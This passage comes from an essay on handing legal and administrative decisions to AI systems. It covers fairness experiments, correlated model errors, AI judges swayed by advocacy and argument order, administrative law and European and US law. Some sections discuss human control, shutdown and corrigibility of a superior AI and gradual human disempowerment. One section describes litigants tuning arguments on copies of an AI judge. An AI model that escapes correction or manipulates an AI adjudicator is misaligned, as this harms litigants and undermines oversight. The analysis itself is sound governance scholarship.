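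Huq's criticism leaves room for a narrower right, because the four grounds may support a human decision in criminal sentencing even if they don't support one in every case. His substitute also does little for a person the system has wronged. Calibration describes how a system performs over many cases, so a woman who wrongly loses her benefit may learn that the system works as well as promised and still have no money for rent. She has a strong claim to have her own case corrected, though not necessarily by a human. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

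### The robot court experiments

Sumption also predicts that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine than from a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested something close to this. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story in which a man loses a case. In one version he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, in another he asks for bail, and in the third he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decides, with or without a hearing, and the decision is easy or hard to understand. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

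| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Decision easy to understand | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised fairness ratings by 0.582 points, almost exactly the gap between the algorithm and a human. Participants rated an algorithm with both as no less fair than a human with neither. But a human court can offer both too, and they raised ratings for humans by about as much. So this closes the gap only if the AI system makes a hearing affordable and the human court doesn't provide one.

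The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally capable, but participants still thought the algorithm was less accurate. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia estimate that this belief explains 29 per cent of the gap in the second experiment, and that doubts about the algorithm's thoroughness explain another 27 per cent. The feeling that John had no voice explains only 2 per cent. On these estimates, if everybody believed the two were equally accurate, the gap would shrink from about 0.59 to 0.42 points. The estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check.

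Two papers published in 2026 found the gap again. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 7,651 participants, an arrangement in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. This removed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern. People do rate AI judges as less fair when considering a stranger's case, though the difference was about half a point out of seven in the earlier experiments.

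These ratings don't measure whether a procedure is fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that adding a human reviewer removed the gap even when the review was minimal. Yet a judge who barely looks at the algorithm's recommendation gives John hardly any more consideration, mercy or reasoning than the algorithm did. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

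The ratings also seem to depend on whether people like the result. In the first experiment, the average rating was about 3.6 for a human who refused the camera refund and about 4.4 for an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence. This is probably because people thought John deserved his money back and had less sympathy for him as a bank robber, rather than because they find algorithmic sentencing fairer than human arbitration.

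Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. A ministry that saves money on judges could therefore lose some of those savings if people think the new procedure is unfair and fewer of them comply. But people's satisfaction with a procedure does not justify it if it denies them something they are entitled to.

### From a parking fine to a prison sentence

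The objections vary a great deal in strength with the kind of decision, even if accuracy is equal throughout.

| Objection | Parking fine | Benefits claim | Prison sentence | Research grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Weak: the rule and a photograph are usually enough | Strong: the claimant needs them to appeal or reapply | Strong | Little force |
| Role reversal | Weak | Moderate | Strong | None |
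| Mercy and discretion | Weak, if drivers can plead an emergency | Strong when a life doesn't fit the form | Strong | None |
| Right to a human decision | Weak | Open to dispute | Strong | None |

A driver who overstays a parking limit by 40 minutes pays a small fine under a clear rule. A driver who stopped because a passenger had a heart attack needs a way to say so, and an official can handle such exceptions separately.

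A benefits claim is harder because the claimant may depend on the money and may have circumstances that nobody anticipated. She needs reasons she can use and a chance to explain herself. If an AI system provides both, and can respond to what she tells it, the remaining case for a human decision-maker is fairly weak. If it can only score her answers to 20 fixed questions, the objection about discretion is enough to rule out giving it the decision.

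All four objections are strongest for prison sentences. A sentence expresses blame and takes away years of someone's life, and it's reasonable to want that blame to come from people who are subject to the same law. Someone who accepts the argument from role reversal won't give it up for any gain in accuracy. Others may treat it as one serious objection among several, and would then have to say how many wrongful or excessive sentences they would tolerate to keep a human judge.

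A committee that allocates research grants doesn't punish applicants or take away anything they are entitled to. Some funders already draw lots between proposals of similar quality, and a lottery provides no reason for choosing one applicant over another. Mercy would be out of place, because funding one applicant out of pity would take money from a better proposal. Committee members often apply for grants themselves, so they meet the condition of role reversal, being subject to the same kind of decisions they make, but this creates conflicts of interest as much as it promotes fairness.

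The closest experimental evidence comes from *Ruled by robots* (2024), in which over 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for dividing money between people, but rated decisions made by humans more favourably. Grant applicants can still insist on published criteria and equal treatment. If the money is public, they can also insist on enough explanation to see that the funder applied its criteria. An AI system can in principle meet all these demands, so the case against using one for grants has to rest on its accuracy, its cost or who controls it.

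## Where the comparison between AI systems and human institutions fails

People who want to give decisions to AI systems often answer objections by pointing out that human institutions have the same faults. For example, nobody can directly observe a judge's reasoning, and ministries make mistakes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) develops this reply into a serious argument. Legislatures already give decisions to agencies that know far more than they do about medicines or banks, and that may have aims of their own, for instance because an industry has captured them. Administrative law lets legislatures and courts use such agencies while keeping some control over them, and Caputo thinks it holds lessons for AI systems. He is writing about decisions on how to govern AI, but the argument would apply equally to decisions made by a benefits office.

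### Five lessons from administrative law

Caputo starts from the idea that expertise and control can be balanced. If Congress or the courts interfere with an agency too often, they lose the benefit of its expertise, but if they never interfere, the agency may pursue its own aims. The American balance shifted in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the courts' forty-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

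Caputo also argues that legislatures should delegate only for limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a major question. Some matters may be too important to delegate. Caputo suggests that humans should design the rules for military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI system that designs them.

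Checking how a decision was made can partly make up for not understanding the decision itself. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency's limit on a chemical is right, but it can check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems. He thinks that techniques for looking inside a model, or for monitoring the reasoning it writes down as it works, might provide a stronger guarantee than courts get from officials.

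Public participation is another safeguard, because the people a rule affects often know things that the agency doesn't. His last lesson is that relying on somebody more competent isn't always a bad idea. Congress couldn't do the agencies' work itself and remain a representative legislature.

Caputo applies these lessons to decisions that AI companies face. A company has to decide at what point a system needs a comprehensive safety evaluation, and an AI system with clear guidance could research and propose that threshold. An AI system could also decide where to send a limited number of red-teamers, who attack a company's models to find their weaknesses. Companies already use software to decide how much computing power each user's request receives. If access to computing power becomes essential to ordinary life, Caputo thinks users may need enforceable rights to it, much as people who depend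 on public benefits have procedural rights now.

Caputo says that an accountable human might still have to make the final decision on the safety threshold, and he wants a human to sign off on big shifts in the case of the red-teamers. Both arrangements are closer to having a human approve an AI's draft than to transferring the decision to an AI. Only the software that allocates computing power makes decisions automatically, and he wants the people it affects to have procedural protection. He calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of AI.

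*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes AI models as closely analogous to judges. A judge looks for patterns in precedents and extends them to a new case, and a model does something similar with its training data. When several answers fit the past equally well, both need values to choose between them. This is a fair description of how each reaches an answer. But precedents are also public, so a lawyer can argue that an earlier case was different or ask a higher court to overrule it, whereas nobody can ask a court to overrule a passage in a model's training data.

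### What keeps an official in line

Administrative law was made for human officials, and it relies on facts about them that nobody needed to write down. One is that officials live under the rules they make. The argument from role reversal treats this as a matter of principle, but it also helps officials notice problems. An official who sets parking fines probably parks a car herself and will find out fairly soon if a sign is impossible to read, whereas an AI system gets that information only when someone complains.

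Officials can also lose their jobs or go to prison. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of central banks. Legislators can see whether a bank has met its inflation target, question its leaders in public and replace them through the appointments process. Rost says that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the decision-maker isn't a person. That seems too strong, since a ministry can replace a model more easily than a governor. But the ministry does lose a deterrent. Imprisoning an official for taking bribes can discourage her colleagues from doing the same, while deleting a model has no such effect on other models. The ministry can still fine the supplier or cancel its contract, which may be enough to discourage careless work. The incentive to behave well then belongs to a company, which raises the separate question of whether a private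 owner should have authority over public decisions at all.

Another difference is that officials can refuse orders. Suppose a minister secretly wants a benefits office to reject most claims from one town. If the office has 200 caseworkers, he has to give the order to many people, and some will object or call a newspaper. With an AI system, he may need only one engineer to change the instructions, and every copy will follow them the next morning. A ministry can partly replace this safeguard by publishing every change to the instructions and requiring an independent body to approve it. Relying on caseworkers also has drawbacks, because they can refuse lawful orders too, or do favours for relatives.

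Many judges serve until they retire, while a commercial model may last only a year or two, so limited terms distinguish human officials from AI systems less than they seem to. The difference is in who sets the term, since a constitution or statute usually fixes when a judge leaves, whereas a supplier can withdraw a model when it likes.

Several other differences favour the AI system, and people often overlook them when they compare it with an agency. The most valuable is that a court can run the system again on the same case. Suppose the court discovers that its system has been reading "household use" too narrowly. It can correct the instructions, rerun the year's 20,000 guarantee claims and identify the, say, 640 buyers whose results change. If human judges had made the mistake, a higher court could correct the rule for future cases, but nobody could say with confidence which earlier losers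 would have won.

A court can test an AI system on thousands of old claims before the system decides a real one, while a candidate for a judgeship may go through only an interview and reference checks. Researchers can also partly inspect a model's workings, though Rost notes that current methods pick out individual features of its processing and don't explain whole decisions.

These advantages depend on access to the exact version of the AI system that made the decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI models as judges and had to use a newer Gemini model in their follow-up experiments because the original was no longer available. A court that lost access to its model in this way could not rerun old cases on the system that had decided them.

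### Three judges, or one judge three times

A court can appoint three judges and follow the majority. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If an AI system is also right 80 per cent of the time, following the majority of three identical copies that always give the same answer leaves the accuracy at 80 per cent.

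Disagreement among independent judges is also a sign that a case is difficult. The judges are unanimous in 52 per cent of cases, and 98.5 per cent of their unanimous decisions are right. Copies of an AI system always agree, so their agreement doesn't show that a case is easy or that their decision is right.

Most panels are somewhere in between. Suppose all three judges follow the same habit in a share *c* of cases, so they are right or wrong together, and decide the rest independently. The majority is then right in 89.6 − 9.6 × *c* per cent of cases.

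| Share of cases decided by a common habit (*c*) | Majority is right | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent judges) | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.25 | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| 0.75 | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Shared habits reduce the reliability of unanimous decisions faster than that of majority decisions. When a quarter of cases depend on a shared habit, majority decisions are only 2.4 percentage points less accurate, but unanimous decisions are more than five times as likely to be wrong.

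Human judges don't belong in the top row either. They went to similar law schools and read the same precedents, and the federal judges in the war crimes experiment tended to respond to the same sympathetic details. The relevant comparison is between *c* for human judges and *c* for a panel of different AI models, but nobody seems to have measured both on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would have produced a third. On another set the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models,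 even when different companies had built them. A court that picks the three best models on the market may therefore get three that make similar mistakes.

The court could look for variety among less accurate models, but adding them could make the panel less accurate than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly, and the worst 57.7 per cent. Suppose a panel choosing between two results had one judge as accurate as the best model and two as accurate as the worst. Even if their errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 77.5 per cent of the time, so the court would do better to use the best model alone.

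Some of the overlap that Kim and colleagues found may come from the questions, because certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate this cause from similarity between the models by comparing each pair of models with what the remaining models choose when they are wrong. An exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some high-confidence errors, but the result was based on only 46 questions and was not statistically significant.

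Figures for how often models give identical wrong answers also don't translate directly into *c*. The washing-machine case has only two main outcomes, so any two judges who are wrong will agree. The court needs to know how often different models are wrong on the same claims, which it could measure by running several models on old cases that a careful panel of judges has decided again.

Correlated errors also affect people who apply more than once. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent received none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of these applicants too, because they were unsuitable. Still, a researcher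 whose grant proposal fails at one funder now hopes that the next committee will judge it differently, and she has less reason to hope for that if every funder uses an AI system, even a different one.

The same problem affects appeals from one AI system to another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A system reviewing an appeal may therefore approve many of the first system's mistakes.

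### When the better advocate wins

In a lawsuit, the judge hears two sides that want opposite results. Suttle and Lillis recreated this with AI models in every role. They took 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals on which the judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was plainly wrong. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judges, using different models and settings, decided 24,000 trials. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the quality of the advocacy did not affect the judge's decisions.

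The stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. (The paper's text gives 71 per cent as the upper figure, but its table supports 70.) When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. The range was about 66 to 79 per cent when the judge was a large commercial model, and about 75 to 91 per cent when it was a large model that anyone can download. This makes the choice awkward for a court that would prefer a downloadable model so that it can keep its files on its own computers.

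Listening to good arguments is part of a judge's job, so not all of this is a fault. The advocates did slightly better when they received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that the AI judges responded partly to legal content. But the AI judges also seem to have responded to something other than legal content. Two law graduates compared the advocates' work and agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

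The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, with no legal justification. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the two sides' positions in the prompt, the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. The large commercial models did better than most, at 11 to 18 per cent. Unlike a court with only human judges, a court using a model could run each claim in both orders and send it to a judge if the results differed.

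There is not enough evidence to say that AI judges are easier to sway than human ones. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows how persuadable human judges are in similar cases, because finding out would require experiments on them. The paper's cases were also deliberately difficult. A skilled advocate would probably make less difference to a claim that depends on whether the buyer complained within 14 days.

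Litigants can practise on a copy of an AI judge, which is its clearest difference from a human judge. If the court uses a model that anyone can buy or download, the retailer can write 50 versions of its defence, test each repeatedly on its own copy, and file the one that wins most often. The buyer could do the same in theory, but she has only one claim, while the retailer may have hundreds over which to spread the cost. The court could keep its model and instructions secret, but then outsiders couldn't test them, and independent testing was one of the AI system's advantages.

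A procedure that looks fair can affect different models in different ways. Suttle and Lillis asked models to decide a case without hearing any arguments, and then gave them an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11 per cent of the time when it saw only the case and the argument, but 55 per cent of the time when it also saw its own earlier decision. For GPT-5.1, seeing the earlier decision lowered the rate from 17 to 11 per cent. If a court showed its draft judgment to the loser and invited a reply, this might give the loser too good a chance of reversing the result with one model, and make hardly any difference with another.

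### Institutions that need people

Officials who can refuse an order are one example of how institutions depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, but also without trying, because a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence accounts for most of the agreement between what institutions do and what people want, and that it's easy to overlook because it has always been there.

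*Rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, ordinary states could come to resemble rentier states. The security forces might no longer contain people who could disobey. The law could also become so complicated that people would need an AI system's help to deal with it. People might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems to work out what the law was and what to change.

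The argument has little force when applied to one small-claims court. At 40 minutes each, 20,000 guarantee claims take about 13,300 hours a year, which is the work of eight or nine judges. A state that no longer needs those judges still needs nearly everyone else. The danger is that many transfers, each justified on its merits, could together leave the state with little need for human officials. This is hard to see when each proposal is judged separately. A government that took this seriously would also track the total, such as the share of its decisions about individuals that a person still makes.

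Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and they have changed the course of many technologies. He thinks it is implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Judges and lawyers seem to support his case, since they are organised and have strong reasons to resist, although one of those reasons is to protect their own jobs.

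Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that losses in one area weaken people's defences in another, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence politics. So the dispute is about whether opposition would be strong enough and early enough. Neither paper can settle that, because Jedlička offers historical analogies and Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms that nobody has yet seen operating at full strength.

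Dependence may also matter less than they claim. Courts hear cases brought by pensioners and prisoners, whose labour the state hardly needs. Norway has great oil wealth and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. These examples suggest that strong legal rights can survive when the state no longer depends on the people who hold them. Norway's history also suggests that a country should secure those rights before it replaces its human officials with AI systems.

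### A limited mandate for a superior mind

Caputo's comparison assumes that overseers who know less than an agency can still judge its work. Rost asks what would happen if they could not. He imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. A constitution restricts the system to one area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can shut the system down and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

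Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition. It fails on four, for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove. The last column below shows the same tests applied to a much more modest system that decides guarantee claims today.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's result for the superior system | A system for guarantee claims |
|---|---|---|---|
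| Legitimacy | Reasons that citizens can assess | Fails; needs new political theory | People can follow the stated reasons, if not always trust them |
| Accountability | Openness, a duty to answer, sanctions | Depends on technical progress | Possible through the ministry and the supplier |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress | Possible while there are judges able to take over |
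| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails; needs new political theory | Possible if a judge hears appeals |
| Subsidiarity | Power only where lower bodies cannot cope | Fails; better design might help | At risk, because success invites expansion |
| Resilience | Others can carry on if it breaks down | Fails; better design might help | Fails if one model decides every claim |

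He finds that the checks on an AI system depend on one another more than the checks on a human institution do. In a human institution, the other checks can still work when one is weak. A central bank may keep its reasoning secret, for example, but still have to answer to a committee, and its governor can still lose the post. If nobody can tell whether an AI system has decided well, openness and questioning achieve little, and no one knows when to impose a sanction. Having several checks then adds no more protection than having several opinions from the panel of identical judges.

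One objection is that Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He takes standards from democratic theory, which require people to understand and contest power, and applies them to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He answers that the standards are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but the superior system was still chosen to violate the framework's main assumption. Rost accepts that the problem of legitimacy might have a technical solution if the system's reasoning were merely hidden and people could follow it once researchers had better tools.

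The standard may also be too demanding. Failure on any one of the six dimensions is enough to reject a proposal, yet Rost admits that existing unelected institutions don't satisfy them all perfectly. Someone who supports giving decisions to AI systems could fairly ask why those systems should have to pass a test that the European Commission would struggle to pass.

The analysis also applies only indirectly to present proposals, since a judge can read an AI system's decision about a washing machine and disagree with it. Its account of how a mandate grows applies most directly now. If a system decides guarantee claims quickly and cheaply, a legislature may add tenancy deposits, then unpaid wages. Each step can be democratic and sensible. A crisis can speed up this growth, and so can unclear boundaries, as when a guarantee claim also involves a loan used to buy the machine.

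Rost considers only a single system but suggests that several systems with different aims might check one another. This is probably the most promising answer to the failures of resilience and non-domination. But it depends on the systems making different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more their mistakes tend to coincide.

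## Who may authorise the transfer

Whether a transfer would be good, who is entitled to order it and whose consent it needs are separate questions, though people often argue as if answering one settled the others. A ministry that proves an AI system decides guarantee claims as accurately as judges do, and much faster, may still have no right to install it. A parliament may be entitled to order a bad transfer. A buyer and a retailer may agree to let an AI system decide their dispute, but their agreement doesn't bind the next buyer.

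Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses social media to warn against mistaking good performance for authority. The platforms let far more people publish, but the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Legitimacy here means that people *believe* a power is rightful. A popular AI judge with no legal basis could be legitimate in this sense but have no authority to order a refund.

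### Vos's conditions and Briggs's question

Sir Geoffrey Vos is Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, an April 2026 speech to Scottish judges, he predicted that "basic economics will dictate" that machines inform or direct routine judicial decisions (Vos, 2026). He expects courts to use them at first only if the parties agree, and expects that agreement to become automatic once people see how much faster and cheaper the machine is. He cites a French report by Le Club des Juristes, which recommends considering algorithms for compensation claims such as those for personal injury.

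Vos treats courts differently from the rest of government. He says AI may set the amount of a person's pension, but a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge the amount. He therefore thinks people should give up their right to a human judge only with "fully informed consent", and only after careful debate and new legislation.

Briggs, speaking a month later, called the replacement of judges a "democratic question", which judges should not settle because it depends on what the public wants and will pay for. He guessed that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if the case threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or solvency. He based this guess on conversations during his 2016 review of the courts and cited no survey.

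Both judges want someone outside the judiciary to make the decision, but under Vos's conditions the buyer of the washing machine could still refuse the AI system after Parliament had approved it. Briggs asks what the public would accept, and if the public accepted robots for small disputes, the buyer might have no choice. The size of the claim is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because €480 is trivial to the retailer but may be more than the buyer can save in several months.

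The change could also happen without anyone asking the public Briggs's question. He describes how the English courts went digital through "pilot" practice directions, which are easier to make than ordinary court rules and can override them. One of these introduced electronic filing in a group of London courts in 2015. It was written in a hurry and stayed in force as a pilot for almost ten years before anyone dealt with its drafting errors. A practice direction probably couldn't abolish the judge, but it might make a draft written by AI the normal first step in every small claim.

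### What consent is worth in a slow court

Vos's requirement of consent gives people little protection if the alternative to the AI system is poor. Suppose the buyer spends €10 a week at a launderette while she waits for a decision on her claim, which would take 41 weeks from a judge and one week from the AI system. Waiting for the judge costs her an extra €400. With €480 at stake, the judge is the better choice only if he would raise her chance of winning by more than 83 percentage points (400/480). She will therefore almost certainly consent to the AI system, even if she thinks it is much worse than a judge.

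If the human court took 10 weeks, the extra wait would cost her €90, and a difference of 19 percentage points would be enough to make her choose the judge. A ministry that wants consent to be meaningful therefore has to shorten the queue for judges first, because it could otherwise increase consent just by letting the queue grow.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a harsher version of this problem in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). The court held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely given up her right to a fair hearing in court when she accepted arbitration, because she could not have competed professionally otherwise. A wait of 41 weeks is much less severe, so the buyer's consent would probably count, though this is less clear for a wait of five years.

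The retailer, by contrast, keeps the €480 while the case is pending, so it has a reason to refuse the faster procedure whenever it expects to lose. If both sides must consent, the party that profits from delay has a veto. A legislature could let the consumer alone choose, but that would impose the AI system on the retailer, which also has a right to a fair hearing.

### Fifty pence each

A vote avoids the veto but creates a different problem, because most voters will never have a trial. In the invented court described earlier, which hears 100,000 claims a year, human judges cost £20 million and an AI system makes 3,000 more errors, each costing £2,000. If the system cost almost nothing to run, 40 million taxpayers would save 50p each. The extra errors would cost £6 million, or 15p per taxpayer. A voter who is as likely as anyone else to suffer one of those errors could sensibly vote for the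 AI system.

This reasoning is fair enough for disputes over faulty washing machines, since anybody might buy one. It is much weaker for evictions, because most homeowners know they will never face eviction as tenants. It is also weaker for decisions about convicted prisoners and asylum seekers, most of whom cannot vote in the UK. Briggs is right that judges shouldn't decide the matter alone, but a majority's preference is a poor justification for saving money when the risk falls only on other people.

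### What European law forbids

Legal rights exist partly to limit what a majority can do. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in any case that decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. Whether a machine could ever be such a tribunal is, according to Vos, a "massively difficult question". Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reports that he had already raised it in February and warned that the public would not accept a fully automated justice system.

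No judgment of the Strasbourg court appears to answer the question. The court has long allowed bodies that are not tribunals to make the first decision, as long as people can then go to a court with full power to re-examine the facts and the law. Article 6 also requires a decision "within a reasonable time", so a human court can breach it by being too slow. Article 6 doesn't cover asylum decisions, where errors can be fatal, but EU law gives asylum seekers a separate right to a court.

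Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a limited right to a human decision. Vos says that it "seemingly prevents" automated decisions about people's legal rights, but it allows them if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises the decision and sets safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A legislature can therefore authorise automated decisions, but a court manager acting alone cannot. Companies have no rights under Article 22, so the retailer can't invoke it. The UK loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

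A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to an AI draft that an official nearly always signs.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. It also classifies many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, but it does not require a person to make each decision. The Act's preamble says that a human must make the final decision in court, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create a prohibition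 by itself. The duties for justice and benefits systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not apply to British courts.

The table applies these rules to the buyer's claim.

| Rule | AI decision, then a full rehearing by a judge | AI decision with no human stage |
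|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Probably allowed | Doubtful, unless both sides freely waive their rights |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed if a law authorises it or she explicitly consents | Her consent is not enough; a law would need other adequate safeguards |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Allowed if people can oversee the system | Hard to reconcile with the preamble |

The law leaves legislatures considerable freedom to automate a first decision, but much less freedom to abolish the judge. Vos expects pressure to change these legal provisions.

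### What an American agency may hand over

American courts have mainly asked whether a public body keeps control of the power Congress gave it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that pay for a telecommunications fund, because the federal regulator remained in charge. An agency could presumably use a supplier's AI system on similar terms, deciding for itself whether to accept what the supplier proposes.

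An agency also needs the legal power to transfer its decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that in 1897 the Supreme Court stopped the first federal regulator from setting railway rates because Congress had not explicitly given it that power. Congress granted it nine years later. Similarly, an official required by statute to decide benefit claims might not be allowed to pass them to an AI system until the legislature explicitly authorises it.

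The quality of a decision matters little if the wrong body makes it. A recent example is the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). In April 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Its staff had used ChatGPT to pick out grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the endowment's acting chairman appeared to have signed the cancellation letters, but DOGE had added his signature.

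Judge Colleen McMahon held that the grant cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. DOGE would have lacked that authority even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly.

### The companies that own the systems

Even a lawful transfer may leave a public decision dependent on a private company. Briggs points out that judges swear an oath to do justice without fear or favour, while a handful of large, mainly American corporations own the AI platforms. These companies owe the UK no loyalty and, in his view, are "just there to make money".

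A company can set up fair procedures and still lack authority. Abiri gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board can improve how Meta uses its power over speech, but it can't explain why Meta should have that power. By the same reasoning, a supplier's appeals panel could correct the buyer's result, but the supplier's right to judge her claim would still have to come from a public body.

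A public body that relies on a supplier may weaken the case for letting it decide. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, trace the legitimacy of agencies to public faith in their expertise. If a benefits office buys a company's system to decide claims and no longer employs anyone who could decide them, the legislature has less reason to trust the office with those decisions.

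*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that models also reflect values their users never chose, because developers' training and design decisions shape what a model treats as reasonable. The paper adds that this should be compared with the existing arrangement. Nobody in the washing-machine case chose the judge's values either, but the judge was appointed through a public process, while the model's developers hold no public office.

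A ministry can reduce this influence by deciding the open questions itself. Publishing a rule that washing sheets from one holiday flat counts as "household use", for example, leaves less for the model to decide. Updates also need attention, because the supplier can use them to change how the system treats claims without changing any published rule. Caputo proposes that when an update materially changes results, such as the share of benefit claims approved, the agency should have to announce and explain it, because the update has in effect amended a rule. He also suggests that governments develop their own AI systems for core functions. That would remove the company's role but give a minister more direct control over the system.

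### "The devil made me do it"

DOGE's staff asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" without defining DEI, so the answers relied on ChatGPT's own definition of one of the most disputed terms in American politics. The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any resulting discrimination. Judge McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

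Caputo calls this danger "values laundering", in which officials present a contested choice of values as the neutral result of a technical system. He thinks the risk is greatest for politically charged trade-offs, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions. In his view, AI systems should not make these choices, though they could show legislators who would gain and lose. He considers high-volume decisions under fairly fixed criteria, such as benefits claims, much more suitable for AI.

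But routine decisions can also involve value judgments that are easy to miss. In an invented example, a benefits office can run its system on either of two settings for 10,000 claims.

| Setting | Wrong payments | Wrong refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
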